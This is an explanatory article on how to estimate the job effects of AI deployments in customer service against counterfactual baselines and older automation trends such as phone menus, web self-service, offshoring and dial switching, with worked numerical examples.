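# Separating the effect of new AI from older automation trends

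## What has to be separated, and what is a counterfactual baseline?

Separating the effect of new AI from older automation trends is a problem of causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with cause and effect. For decades before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, companies were already automating office and telephone work or moving it abroad. The new AI that has arrived since consists of language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can read and write, and AI agents, which developers build on those models to carry out whole tasks. When a company deploys such a system and its workforce then shrinks, some of the decline would usually have happened anyway. Any estimate of the AI's effect on jobs therefore depends on an estimate of what the company's workforce would have been that year without it, which nobody can observe.

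In July 2026, for example, the ride-hailing company Uber cut 10% of the jobs in its customer service division. According to Bloomberg's *Uber cuts 10% of customer service jobs to ‘embrace’ AI* (2026), a spokesperson gave three reasons: simpler operations, more work in person, and a continuing effort to "embrace AI". Remote employees also had to move to a hub office, a requirement that can shrink a team even without new software. The head of the division wrote that it had made some strides with AI but needed "an effective organisation to layer AI on", which makes the cuts sound more like part of a plan to use AI than a result of using it.

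Uber's layoffs in the months before and after make the case less clear. In June it had cut 23% of its personnel division, and NDTV reported that a spokesperson said those layoffs had no connection to AI. In September it announced that it would cut 10% of positions across the company, mainly to remove layers of management, and it did not cite AI, as Axios noted in *Uber to cut 10% of workforce* (2026). If a company can cut a tenth of all its jobs for other reasons, the loss of a tenth of its customer service jobs is, on its own, weak evidence that AI had an effect.

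### Deployment impact and its baseline

The deployment impact of an AI system is the difference between an outcome with the system in place and the same outcome, in the same company at the same time, without it. The World Bank's *Impact Evaluation in Practice*, a handbook for people who evaluate public programmes, gives the general formula:

α = (Y | P = 1) − (Y | P = 0)

Y is the outcome, such as the number of people in customer support. P is 1 if the company has deployed the system and 0 if it has not, and α is the impact. The first term can be read from payroll records, but the second can't be observed because a company cannot both deploy and not deploy the system in the same year. A counterfactual baseline is an estimate of this second term, or what would have happened without the technology under study. Every figure for jobs lost to AI includes such an estimate, even if it is unstated.

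"Baseline" can also mean information that evaluators collect before a roll-out starts, as it does in the UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* and in much other evaluation work. Last year's headcount is a baseline in this sense, but it is a counterfactual baseline only if headcount would have stayed the same without the roll-out.

A before-and-after comparison assumes that the outcome would have stayed the same without the intervention. The World Bank handbook calls this a "counterfeit" counterfactual and illustrates it with imaginary rice farmers. They harvest 1,000 kilograms per hectare, receive small loans for fertiliser, and harvest 1,100 a year later. The loans seem to have added 100 kilograms. But if a drought struck in the year of the loans, the farmers would have harvested less than 1,000 without them, so the loans added more than 100. If the weather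 improved, they added less. The comparison can also overstate or understate the effect of AI. A company whose customer numbers are growing fast can install an AI agent, keep its staff constant, and still employ far fewer people than it otherwise would have.

Comparing the company with others that did not deploy AI does not necessarily solve the problem, since the companies that choose to deploy may be the ones already intent on cutting costs. The handbook also illustrates this problem with an invented example, a health insurance subsidy that the government will extend nationally only if it reduces poor households' yearly medical spending by at least $9 per person. Comparing enrolled families before and after gives a saving of $6.60. Comparing them with families who chose not to enrol gives $13.90, or $9.40 after adjusting for household characteristics. The programme therefore misses the $9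 threshold by the first method and meets it by the second, although both use the same data and neither baseline is sound.

The UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation*, updated in May 2026, ranks before-and-after designs with no comparison group lowest, except in the rare case where the intervention is the only plausible explanation. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) describes one such case. In March 1974 Cincinnati Bell began charging 20 cents for a call to local directory assistance, and after years of high use the number of calls dropped immediately and steeply. It is hard to think of another cause for the drop. If a support department shrinks over twelve months while its employer reorganises and calls people back to the office, those changes could also explain the decline.

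### Splitting an observed change into parts

Two of the threats to valid inference that Campbell and Stanley listed in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* cover most of what can go wrong here. "History" means specific events, other than the one under study, that happen between the first measurement and the second. "Maturation" means change that comes with the passage of time itself, such as people growing older, hungrier or more tired. A department can also already be changing in some direction, and Shadish and colleagues use "maturation" for trends of that sort.

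A fall in staff after an AI deployment combines the continuation of the old trend, the effects of other events in the period, and the effect of the AI. The old trend might come from offshoring or from interactive voice response (IVR), the phone systems that answer callers with recorded menus. The other events might be a recession, a lost client or a new office rule. The trend and the other events make up the counterfactual baseline, and the deployment impact is the rest of the fall.

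A hypothetical company has 1,000 people in customer support. That staff has shrunk by 3% a year for several years, while customers' demand for support stayed flat. In January the company installs an AI agent. By December it has 920 people in support, 8% fewer, and it attributes the loss of 80 jobs to the AI. But a slow market also reduced demand for support by 2% that year.

| Step | Support staff | Jobs explained |
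|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | 1,000 | |
| The old trend runs for another year (−3%) | 970 | 30 |
| Demand falls (−2%) | about 951 | about 19 |
| Actual staff at the end of the year | 920 | about 31 left for the AI |

The figure for AI drops from 80 jobs to about 30. (Plain subtraction, 80 − 30 − 20, gives exactly 30. The table applies the 2% to 970 people instead of 1,000, hence the small difference.)

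The arithmetic is easy, but an analyst can get the inputs wrong. If the old trend was 2% a year, about 40 job losses can be attributed to the AI, and if it was 4%, about 21. An error of one percentage point in the trend changes the estimate by roughly a third.

The result also depends on past demand, which the example assumed was flat. If demand had instead been growing by 2% a year while the staff shrank by 3%, the number of people the company needed for a given amount of demand would have been falling by almost 5% a year, and only about 12 jobs would be left to attribute to the AI. If demand had already been falling by 2% a year, the old trend would include that fall, so 50 jobs would be left, because subtracting the fall again would count it twice.

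"Demand" also has to mean customers' need for help, not the number of calls that reach a person. The AI agent answers some calls itself, so an analyst who subtracts the fall in calls reaching a person also subtracts part of the effect under study.

The correction can also increase AI's share. If demand had grown by 5%, the company would have needed about 1,019 people. With a staff of 920, the reduction attributed to AI would be roughly 99 jobs, more than the company actually lost.

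The remainder, or residual, includes the effect of every cause the analyst forgot. If 15 people quit over an office rule that is missing from the table, the analyst will count them in the last row as jobs lost to AI.

A hypothetical case in the UK government's AI guidance combines most of these difficulties. A department replaces a rule-based chatbot with one that runs on a language model, as part of an overhaul of its website, and afterwards fewer people ring its call centre. The old chatbot had never received the website's new information, so its performance is a poor guide to how an up-to-date version would have done. The evaluators in the example note that the overhaul came two months before the new chatbot, and that user satisfaction improved more after the chatbot than after the overhaul. They treat this as evidence for the chatbot, which is reasonable, though an overhaul whose benefits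 took two months to build up would produce much the same pattern. They conclude that the chatbot contributed but do not estimate how much.

### Three questions that people confuse

Whether automation of any kind reduced the work, whether new AI reduced it, and whether the pace changed are three separate questions. People often mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

If automation caused all of the old trend in the invented company, then automation of any kind removed about 60 jobs that year, about 30 of them through new AI. The pace of job loss roughly doubled, from 3% a year to about 6% after allowing for demand. If half of the old trend came from offshoring instead, automation of any kind removed only about 45 jobs, but the estimates for new AI and the change in pace stay the same.

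The answers to these questions differ most when new AI takes the place of an older tool. Suppose the company had been about to buy a better phone menu system, which would have removed the usual 3% of jobs, but bought an AI agent instead, which also removed 3%. Automation cut the work, and the AI agent now answers calls that people used to answer. Yet the pace of job loss has not changed, and the deployment impact on jobs is zero, because the staff would have shrunk just as much without the agent. Conversely, the pace can double in a year with no new AI involved, because a company moves a call centre abroad.

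Researchers also study the pace of change across whole economies. As Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* describes, the Budget Lab at Yale compared how fast the mix of occupations has shifted since ChatGPT's release with how fast it shifted after computers and the internet arrived. This kind of comparison can detect an acceleration, but identifying the cause requires further evidence.

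### Level and slope

A lasting effect can shift a trend line up or down, or change its slope. In one example from Shadish and colleagues, the values run 2, 3, 4 up to 12, and after the intervention they continue 10, 11, 12 up to 18. The values still rise by 1 at each step, but the line has dropped, which is a change in level. A before-and-after comparison puts the drop at 2, from 12 to 10. The old trend would have reached 13, so the drop against the counterfactual baseline is 3.

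In the other series, the values again run from 2 to 12, then continue 14, 16, 18 and so on up to 28. The steps double from 1 to 2, which is a change in slope. The gap from the old trend grows from 1 at the first observation after the intervention to 8 at the last.

At the invented company, the eventual size of the effect depends on this distinction. We can ignore the fall in demand and assume that the AI removes an extra 3% of the original jobs in its first year. If that is a one-off drop, the staff then returns to shrinking by 3% a year, but if the AI has changed the slope, the staff keeps shrinking by 6% a year.

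| End of year | Old trend only | Change in level | Change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 970 | 940 | 940 |
| 3 | 913 | 884 | 831 |
| 5 | 859 | 832 | 734 |

The two cases are identical after one year, but after five, the AI accounts for about 27 jobs in one and 125 in the other. A company's headcount a year after deployment is therefore not enough to extrapolate from.

Effects can also arrive late. Shadish and colleagues discuss a study of a US law that, from November 1989, required alcohol containers to carry a warning about birth defects. The researchers tracked drinking among pregnant women at a Detroit clinic, where it already seemed to be declining. The law appeared to speed up the decline slightly, beginning about seven months after it took effect. Some delay made sense because shops still had unlabelled bottles to sell. New AI in a company that has automated for years could plausibly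 have a similar effect, slightly speeding up an existing decline after a delay. Such an effect is hard to detect, partly because more rival explanations fit as the delay grows.

With language models, even the start date is debatable. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues that no single release date cleanly separates the periods before and after AI. Within one company, a pilot may grow into a full roll-out, and the underlying model may change as it does.

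Estimating a trend also takes a lot of data. Each month's staff figure resembles the previous month's, so ordinary statistical tests, which assume independent observations, do not apply. The usual advice is to have about 100 observations, or more than eight years of monthly figures, though shorter series can still rule out some explanations. Where the history is too short, it can help to use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one.

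### Which outcome, and whose baseline?

So far the outcome has been employment, but AI can affect other outcomes too. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, said that its AI agent had allowed it to cut its support workforce by almost half, as ITPro reported in *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support...* Salesforce also says that the agent resolves 63% of the questions customers bring to its help site, with roughly the same satisfaction scores as human staff. Employment, the share of questions resolved without a person, and the quality of service each need a separate baseline.

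The baseline for the 63% is the share of those questions that help pages and older chatbots would have settled in the same year, which is unlikely to be zero. Such a share is called the containment rate, the proportion of contacts that an automated system finishes without passing them to a person. A company can raise this rate by making a person harder to reach, so it is a poor measure of quality. Comparing satisfaction scores can also mislead. If the AI agent takes the easy questions and leaves the hard ones to human staff, the staff's scores may fall, making the agent look better than it is.

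Hiring usually changes before employment does. Suppose 300 of the invented company's 1,000 people leave every year. The company hires 270 replacements if it shrinks by 3%, as in the baseline, and 240 if it shrinks by 6%. In the second case, hiring is 11% below its baseline while employment is only 3% below, and the company has laid nobody off.

Costs follow their own trend, because wages, software licence fees and the price of running a model all change for reasons unrelated to the deployment. Any of these measures can also jump because somebody changed how it is counted, a problem that Campbell and Stanley call instrumentation. If a company redefines a "resolved" contact in the month it installs its AI agent, it can't directly compare the number of resolved contacts before and after. The UK government's AI guidance acknowledges that a baseline for every relevant outcome takes a great deal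 of data, and advises evaluators to decide early which outcomes matter most.

Few companies publish figures of this kind, so many researchers instead compare occupations ranked by exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or already does. Exposure does not measure job loss. According to TechInformed, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes exposure categories alongside its employment projections and warns against reading the categories as forecasts of employment or worker replacement.

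## How was customer service automated before language models?

The invented company in the previous section was losing 3% of its support staff a year before it installed an AI agent. In the US as a whole, the number of customer service representatives grew by more than half between 2002 and 2022, even though companies had spent decades handing calls over to machines. A counterfactual baseline for this work therefore has to track both the share of contacts that machines finish and the number of people who handle the rest, since the second can grow even as the first rises.

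### Phone menus

The first task that companies automated was connecting calls. An automatic call distributor is a switch that sends each incoming call to a free employee, a job that switchboard operators used to do by hand. Large US telephone companies had such systems in the 1950s, and Continental Airlines installed a famous one in 1973, according to Fin's *Customer Support Automation History*. Employees still answered the customers' questions, and the distributor made it practical to put hundreds of them in one building and keep them all busy. It therefore helped create the jobs that later technologies would threaten.

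Rose's *A Brief History of AI in Customer Support* dates the arrival of interactive voice response (IVR) in customer service to the 1980s. Fin and Rose's employer both sell customer service software, so their histories are more reliable for dates than for claims about results. Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum's *Telephone Call Centers*, a 2003 review of academic research, describes how equipment handles a call to an airline. The airline's switch passes the call to the IVR, which plays a menu. A caller who wants flight times presses 1, keys in a few details, hears a synthesised voice read out the answer and hangs up. A caller who asks for a person goes to the call distributor, which looks for a logged-in staff member who speaks the caller's language and knows the right kind of booking, then puts the call through or keeps the caller on hold.

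Almost twenty years before ChatGPT, Gans and colleagues wrote that customers of many banks completed roughly 80% of their calls in the IVR without speaking to anyone, a containment rate of 80%. They gave this round figure without a source, and many people who call banks only want their balance. The figure also doesn't mean that banks needed 80% fewer staff, because customers wouldn't have made some of those calls if they had had to wait for a clerk. Suppose a bank's staff answer 100 calls an hour. After the bank installs an IVR, customers check their balances more often and calls rise to 300 an hour, of which the IVR completes 240. The containment rate is 80%, but staff still answer 60 calls an hour, only 40% fewer than before.

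However, the containment rate leaves out the time that the IVR saves on calls it does not finish. Callers who want a person can first spend about 30 seconds identifying themselves to the machine, which saves an employee that time.

Banks were well ahead of most call centres. *The U.S. Call Center Industry 2004* (Batt, Doellgast and Kwon, 2004) surveyed managers at about 470 US centres and found that 37% used what it called interactive voice recognition (IVR). *The Global Call Centre Report* (Holman, Batt and Holtgrewe, 2007) covered almost 2,500 centres in 17 countries and found that 40% of those serving the general public used IVR, compared with 25% of those serving businesses.

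Speech recognition let callers say what they wanted instead of pressing keys. The British building society Nationwide was using it for telephone banking by 1995, according to Fin, and by 2003 the newest systems could interpret fairly complex requests. Speech recognition mostly gave callers another way to reach services that the IVR already offered, so its effect on containment is hard to separate from that of the menus.

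Menus also sorted callers by how long their questions would take to answer. Staff at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, answered about 36 million calls in fiscal year 1994, according to the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Telephone Assistance* explains that the IRS later changed its menu to send callers with questions in complex areas of tax to a voice mailbox, and they got a call back within two working days. Employees still had to answer these questions, which took 20 to 30 minutes each.

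### Websites and apps

From the late 1990s, companies moved many of the same look-ups to the web. By 2004, 56% of the US centres in Batt and colleagues' survey had some form of web service. In *Cost Structure, Customer Profitability, and Retention Implications of Self-Service Distribution Channels*, Campbell and Frei (2009) studied a large US bank whose customers used its website almost entirely for information. In June 2006, about 90% of online transactions were look-ups of account details or history. In the branches, 86% of transactions were deposits or cashed cheques, which the website could not handle. Smartphone apps, which spread after 2008, offered the same account pages and later added some of the missing tasks, such as depositing a cheque by photographing it.

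Automation appealed because it could lower costs. The average customer service call cost an estimated $7, according to a survey of telecoms managers covered in destinationCRM's *Communications Providers Are at Crossroads Over Adding New Services*. The research firm Forrester put a web session at $1 and an email at $10, so newer channels were not always cheaper. The gap between online and phone costs was far wider at the IRS, where an online transaction cost about 19 cents and a phone call $60, according to GAO figures in the National Taxpayers Union's *5 Important Takeaways from Watchdog's Report on IRS Customer Service*.

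Cost-per-call figures should be treated with caution. *Access to the Toll-Free Telephone System Was Significantly Improved in 2003* reports that the IRS had no financial system that could accurately track its cost per call that year. Even an accurate average would overstate the savings from a website, because the calls it replaces tend to be short and many visits replace no call at all. Taxpayers visited the IRS website more than 375 million times in 2012, according to GAO's *IRS Website* (2013). If every visit had replaced a $60 call, the savings would have exceeded $22 billion, far more than the agency's budget.

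Two studies found that phone calls increased when customers went online. Campbell and Frei compared 40,027 bank customers who began using online banking with the same number who had signed up but never used it, matched on their earlier habits. The customers who went online used cash machines and the automated phone line less but branches and the call centre more, and the bank's estimated cost of serving them rose. The website had replaced some use of other machines, while its fuller account information probably gave people more to ask about.

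Kumar and Telang (2012), in *Does the Web Reduce Customer Service Cost?*, found that use of a large US health insurer's web portal led to 14% more phone calls. Calls about information that was clear and easy to find on the site fell by 29%, but calls about ambiguous information, which is common in health insurance, rose substantially.

Both studies used difference-in-differences, and each covers a single company. Customers also chose when to go online. Someone who falls ill may look up a claim online and ring the insurer in the same week, and the illness would explain both. Kumar and Telang tested for this kind of selection and report that their result held, and Campbell and Frei found no difference in trend between their two groups before enrolment. The matching could still have missed a need that arose suddenly at the moment of enrolment. But the findings agree with the retail trade's experience.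 Catalogue companies had expected web self-service to cut their payrolls, but Kislik writes in *Rethink Your (Web-Influenced) Call Center* that many of the savings proved "elusive".

The IRS had a similar experience. The GAO found that the share of tax returns filed electronically rose from 58% in 2007 to 82% in 2012. Over the same period, the share of callers seeking a person who reached one fell from 81% to 68%, and the average wait grew from 4.6 to 17 minutes. Staffing also affects waiting times, so these figures do not show that electronic filing generated calls, but many people clearly still phoned.

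### Chatbots and software for staff

Live chat on websites spread quickly in the 2010s. According to Fin, 38% of contact centres offered it in 2013 and 65% in 2015. At first it let one employee handle several typed conversations at once, but it also gave companies a place to put chatbots. With older chatbots, a programmer writes the replies in advance, and the software follows rules to pick one based on the customer's choices or keywords.

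Companies used rule-based chatbots as a first line because they cost less than staff (Barrett, 2024, *Your next customer service agent could be generative AI*). A successful conversation often ended with the bot sending the customer to a form or a list of steps. Such a contact can appear in the figures for both the chatbot and the website, although it replaces at most one phone call. There are few independent measurements of how many contacts these bots completed.

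By 2022, some bots were already answering questions about company policy. *Automating Call Centers with AI*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares that year, and how a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate him in 2024.

Call centres used machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past data instead of following written rules, mainly in tools that customers did not see. During the 2010s, according to Rose, companies began to use it to predict what customers would need and to detect their mood. Other systems chose which employee should take a call or suggested what to say. This software does not complete any contacts on its own, so it does not change the containment rate, but it can still reduce the number of people a company needs. Representatives in Batt and colleagues' survey dealt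 with about 75 customers a day at 6.1 minutes each. A suggestion that saved 30 seconds per customer would free around 37 minutes of each representative's day, equivalent to about one job in twelve.

### Offshoring

While companies were automating calls, they were also sending them abroad, in both cases to cut costs. Gans and colleagues estimate that staff and other capacity account for 60% to 70% of a call centre's running costs. The two strategies also shared equipment. A system that can route a caller in Atlanta to an office in Dallas can route the same caller to India once international lines are cheap enough. Holman and colleagues attribute the worldwide growth of call centres to the spread of this technology and to the fall in transmission costs after governments deregulated telecoms.

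Offshoring moves a job without automating it. Suppose a US company has 1,000 representatives. An IVR takes over the work of 100 of them, and the company moves another 100 jobs to the Philippines. US employment falls by 200, but an analyst can't tell from the US figures that machines account for only half of the fall. The analyst has to count everyone who answers the company's calls, in any country and on any payroll. That total falls by 100, to 900.

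Contractors do much of this work, so it matters whose payroll the workers are on. In the 17-country survey, subcontractors ran a third of the call centres but employed 56% of the staff. A company that moves its calls to a domestic contractor can eliminate its own support department while national employment stays the same.

Few call centre jobs were offshore at first. *Report Debunks Outsourcing Exodus Concerns* (Myron, 2004) reports that the research firm Datamonitor counted 88,000 offshore and nearshore positions in 2002, about 2% of 4.05 million worldwide, and forecast 241,000 out of 4.78 million by 2007. If the forecast was right, about a fifth of the positions added in those five years were offshore, and employment elsewhere also grew. These counts are rough. Batt and colleagues put call centre employment in the United States alone at 3% of the workforce, or some four million people,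 about as many as Datamonitor counted worldwide.

By 2007, 73% of the Indian call centres in Holman and colleagues' survey served foreign customers, as did 37% of those in Ireland and 35% in Canada. Canada shared a language and time zone with the United States, and it had a cheap currency and public health care, which spared employers the cost of insurance. Datamonitor also expected the Philippines to gain US work, according to destinationCRM's *Losing the Offshoring War*.

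Some overseas call-centre jobs returned to the US. destinationCRM's *Re-shoring Contact Centers* describes a survey in which customers who believed they had reached an overseas centre rated their satisfaction 26 points lower than those who believed they had reached a US one. The customers were guessing, and a bad call may itself have led some of them to guess "overseas". Returning work raises US employment, which can hide automation happening at the same time. Automation can also eliminate jobs abroad without changing the US figures, as when a US company's new software takes over calls that people in Manila used to answer.

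### US employment up to 2022

The official count of customer service representatives can't be extended consistently into the 1990s because the Bureau of Labor Statistics changed its classification of occupations at the end of that decade. For 1999, Gans and colleagues cite an industry estimate of 1.55 million people answering calls in US call centres, along with a growth rate of more than 8% a year. The official figures come from the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*, *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005* and *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2022*. Data USA's *Customer service representatives* uses a different data source and gives somewhat higher numbers.

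| Year | Official count | Data USA |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 1,854,750 | |
| 2005 | 2,067,700 | |
| 2014 | | 2,450,337 |
| 2022 | 2,879,840 | 2,996,554 |

The official count rose by 55% in twenty years, a little over 2% a year, while Data USA's rose by 22% in eight years, about 2.5% a year.

The definition changed between 2005 and 2022. In 2002 and 2005 it covered people who answer enquiries about products and services and "handle and resolve complaints". By 2022 it covered those who give "basic or scripted information in response to routine inquiries" and who may handle general complaints, and it excluded people who mainly do technical support. A narrower definition would normally lower the count, so growth under the old definition may have been faster than 55%. The size of this effect is unclear, so small changes across the break are weak evidence of a trend.

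The occupation also includes people who work outside call centres. In 2022 only about 10% of customer service representatives worked in business support services, the industry that includes contract call centres. Another 213,490 worked for general merchandise retailers, many of them presumably at service desks in shops, where a phone menu could not replace them.

Rising employment does not show that automation had no effect. Growth in the number of people working in US call centres slowed a great deal, and automation, offshoring and a maturing market could each explain part of the slowdown. If the number had kept growing by 8% a year from 1999, it would have reached about 9 million by 2022, but that is not a sound counterfactual baseline because a young industry cannot keep up such a pace for long. Automation could have slowed growth through reduced hiring alone, since about a third of the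 staff in Batt and colleagues' survey left every year.

### Why jobs grew while machines took calls

The number of people a company needs depends on more than its containment rate:

staff = contacts × share left for people × time per contact ÷ working time per person

Suppose that over ten years a company's containment rate rises from 40% to 60%, so the share of contacts left for people falls from 60% to 40%. Meanwhile, its contacts double, and the average call that reaches a person lengthens from 5 minutes to 7. For every 100 contacts at the start, staff spent 60 × 5 = 300 minutes on calls. Ten years later there are 200 contacts, of which 80 reach a person, and staff spend 80 × 7 = 560 minutes. The company needs 87% more staff even though it has automated a larger share of its service.

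The number of customer contacts grew partly because companies had more to explain. New telecoms services could draw two or three times as many calls as existing ones, according to the managers in destinationCRM's account. Contacting companies also became cheaper after AT&T introduced toll-free numbers in 1967, and by 1998 about 40% of the 260 million calls on its network each business day were toll-free. Online banking similarly led to substantially more transactions once customers could check their accounts without a trip or a wait.

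Some of the growth was work moved from elsewhere. Holman and colleagues note that few banks had customer call centres before the 1990s, and that many then shifted services from local branches to remote centres. A job in one of these centres could therefore add to customer service employment while replacing a job at a bank counter.

The calls that reached people grew longer on average because machines handled the short ones. If ten callers need one minute each and ten need nine minutes, staff spend 100 minutes on them. An IVR that finishes all the one-minute calls has a containment rate of 50% but reduces the work by only 10%. The average call that reaches a person goes from five minutes to nine, even though staff are no slower and customers' problems are no harder. An analyst who compares average call times before and after a new system needs to allow for this.

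### What was already automated by late 2022

By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, most kinds of routine contact had an automated alternative somewhere.

| Contact or task | Tools in use before language models | What tended to remain for people |
|---|---|---|
| Directing a call | Call distributor, phone menu | Callers who chose the wrong option |
| Balances, flight times, refund dates | IVR, account pages, apps | Questions about what the information meant |
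| Payments and transfers | IVR, account pages, apps | Errors and disputes |
| Standard policy questions | Help pages, rule-based chatbots | Exceptions and unclear rules |
| Choosing and prompting staff | Machine learning | The conversation itself |

Few organisations had all of these, and some were well behind. In the early 2010s, the GAO reported that IRS staff were still answering calls about the status of amended returns and the addresses of help centres, which a self-service line could have handled. At the end of 2019, the agency's online services for individuals were still mainly one-way information and payments, according to GAO's *IRS's Online Services* (2019). In 2025, an industry analyst told Communications of the ACM that password resets and balance checks did not need to be "on human agents' plates", which suggests that at some companies they still were. Older software could do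 both, so it might also have produced part of the gain that a language model brings on such tasks.

A further gain in containment also removes a larger share of the contacts that reach people when a company's older tools had already achieved a high containment rate. If a new system raises containment from 80% to 84%, the contacts that reach people fall from 20 in every 100 to 16, a cut of a fifth. A rise from 20% to 24% would cut them by only a twentieth, from 80 to 76.

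## Do automation trends in office work continue by themselves?

Subtracting an old trend from a new fall in employment assumes that the trend would have continued. At the invented company, the estimate of about 30 jobs lost to AI assumed that the support staff would have shrunk by another 3% without the AI agent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics similarly assumes that technology will keep changing at about its past pace, according to its *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025). It projected that office and administrative jobs would fall by 4.5% from 2021 to 2031, partly because of technology (DeZarn, Ilic-Godfrey and Krutsch, *Occupational projections overview, 2021–31*, 2023). Whether the assumption is safe depends on what had been causing the decline.

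### The task model

*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) gave economists their standard account of the cause of these trends. It breaks jobs into tasks and calls a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Routine office and service tasks, such as data entry or answering standard questions, are called routine cognitive work. Reading a scrawled cheque did not count as routine in 2003, because people can't state the rules they use to do it. Computers replace people in routine tasks and make them more productive in nonroutine ones, such as solving problems, persuading and managing.

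The model has one main equation:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

Q is output, L_R is routine labour, L_N is nonroutine labour and C is computer capital. β, which lies between 0 and 1, is the weight of nonroutine tasks in production. The equation adds C to L_R, so a unit of computing can replace a unit of routine labour, and employers will pay no more for the labour than for the computing. When computing gets cheaper, the wage for routine work falls with it and some workers move to nonroutine tasks. If β is one half, a 10% drop in the price of computing raises routine input per unit of nonroutine labour by about 23%, and computers supply all of the increase.

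In the model by Autor and colleagues, the falling price of computing causes the decline in routine work, and the decline stops once the price stops falling. The workers who gain by moving to nonroutine tasks have then moved, and the number left in routine tasks stays constant. The decline also can't begin until computing is cheap enough, since an employer keeps a clerk who costs less than the machine. The model treats the boundary between routine and nonroutine tasks as fixed. In 2003, speech software could recognise words and short phrases but could handle only rudimentary conversation. Language models have moved that boundary, which extends the trend in a different way from making the same computers cheaper.

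Autor and colleagues measured the shift by combining employment data with the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, in which US government examiners had rated more than 12,000 detailed occupations. They ranked occupations by how much routine cognitive work each involved in 1960, on a scale where the average worker that year stood at 50. Between 1970 and 1998, the average worker fell 8.7 points on this scale and rose 11.5 points on the equivalent scale for nonroutine work with other people. These figures measure changes in the mix of work, not the percentage of jobs that disappeared.

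Routine cognitive work increased during the 1960s, so an analyst who extended that trend in 1970 as a baseline would have got the direction wrong. Earlier office technology had increased the demand for clerks because it created information that only people could process. After 1970, the shift away from routine work sped up in each decade, mostly in the industries that were adopting computers fastest. Extending the 1970s trend in a straight line would have understated the effect of the same broad technology in the 1990s.

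Industries that relied more on routine tasks in 1960 later adopted computers faster, as the model implies, but their routine share explains only about a tenth of the differences in adoption. Counting job titles misses part of the change, because almost half of the extra demand for graduates that the model accounts for came from changes in tasks within occupations that kept the same name.

### Losses in recessions

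The decline was also uneven from year to year. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2020) that essentially all the employment losses in routine occupations came in economic downturns, and that the jobs did not come back in the recoveries. One plausible reason is that employers put off disruptive changes until falling sales force them to cut.

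This makes an average rate of decline a poor baseline for any single year. Suppose an occupation of 1,000 people loses 100 jobs in a recession and then stays at 900 for nine years. Its average loss is 10 jobs a year. If employers then adopt new AI during the recovery and 10 jobs go, subtracting the average gives an estimated AI effect of zero, even though the occupation would have lost no jobs that year without AI. If another recession then removes a tenth of the remaining jobs, the same method attributes about 80 losses to AI that would have happened anyway. An analyst needs a history that includes at least one downturn, and has to compare years in the same phase of the business cycle, such as recovery years with other recovery years.

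### Telephone operators

Operators used to connect telephone calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Mechanical switching let callers dial calls themselves, and *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) traces when US cities adopted it. A telephone company typically spent two or three years preparing for the changeover, which took a few minutes. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of young women working as operators then fell by 50% to 80%.

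Feigenbaum and Gross could estimate this because similar cities switched at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial in December 1924, while Lowell, another midsize manufacturing town ten miles away, switched in March 1939. Between those dates, places like Lowell serve as a baseline for what would have happened in places like Lawrence without dial, so the estimate doesn't depend on extending a past trend. The study compared 261 cities that switched before 1940 with almost 2,600 that had not, allowing for differences in population.

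The national figures look nothing like the local ones.

| Year | Operators in the telephone industry | Operators in other industries | Bell telephones on dial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 73,000 | 2,400 | |
| 1920 | 135,000 | 5,700 | |
| 1930 | 182,000 | 22,800 | 32% |
| 1940 | 153,000 | 41,200 | 60% |

AT&T's Bell system, which ran most US telephones, put a large share of them on dial during the 1920s, yet the number of operators in the industry rose by 35% because the network was growing so fast. The number fell by 16% in the 1930s, or by only 5% if the count includes operators on private switchboards in places such as hotels and large firms. The change is clearer in who held the jobs. Young, white, American-born women fell from 59% of the industry's operators in 1930 to 28% in 1940, partly because the remaining work, such as long-distance calls, required more experience.

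AT&T's conversion from manual to mechanical telephone switching ended only in June 1978, on Santa Catalina Island in California, nearly 60 years after the company installed its first dial telephones. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, asked why it took so long. AT&T had built its whole business around operators, including its billing and services, and had to adapt these before the machines were useful. The machines also paid off first in large cities. Each new subscriber adds a possible connection to every existing one, so 100 subscribers can form fewer than 5,000 pairs, while 10,000 can form about 50 million. In 1917 AT&T's engineers recommended mechanical switching for big cities with several exchanges and manual operation elsewhere. Mechanical switching reached smaller places as the equipment improved and their networks grew.

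The long national trend was therefore a series of local shocks, which continued because equipment and towns kept changing. Had both stayed as they were in 1917, the trend would probably have levelled off once the large cities had converted. The Great Depression slowed the conversion because AT&T cut its investment, so the tendency of routine jobs to disappear in recessions may not hold for automation that needs expensive equipment.

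### Bank tellers

Cash machines spread for decades without reducing the number of bank tellers in the United States. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of machines rose from 60,000 to 352,000 and the number of tellers from 500,000 to 527,000, according to Econlife's *Creative Destruction from ATMs* (2015). Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, explains that the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 but only 13 in 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened 43% more of them in urban areas. Tellers also spent more of their time selling financial services, which the machines could not do.

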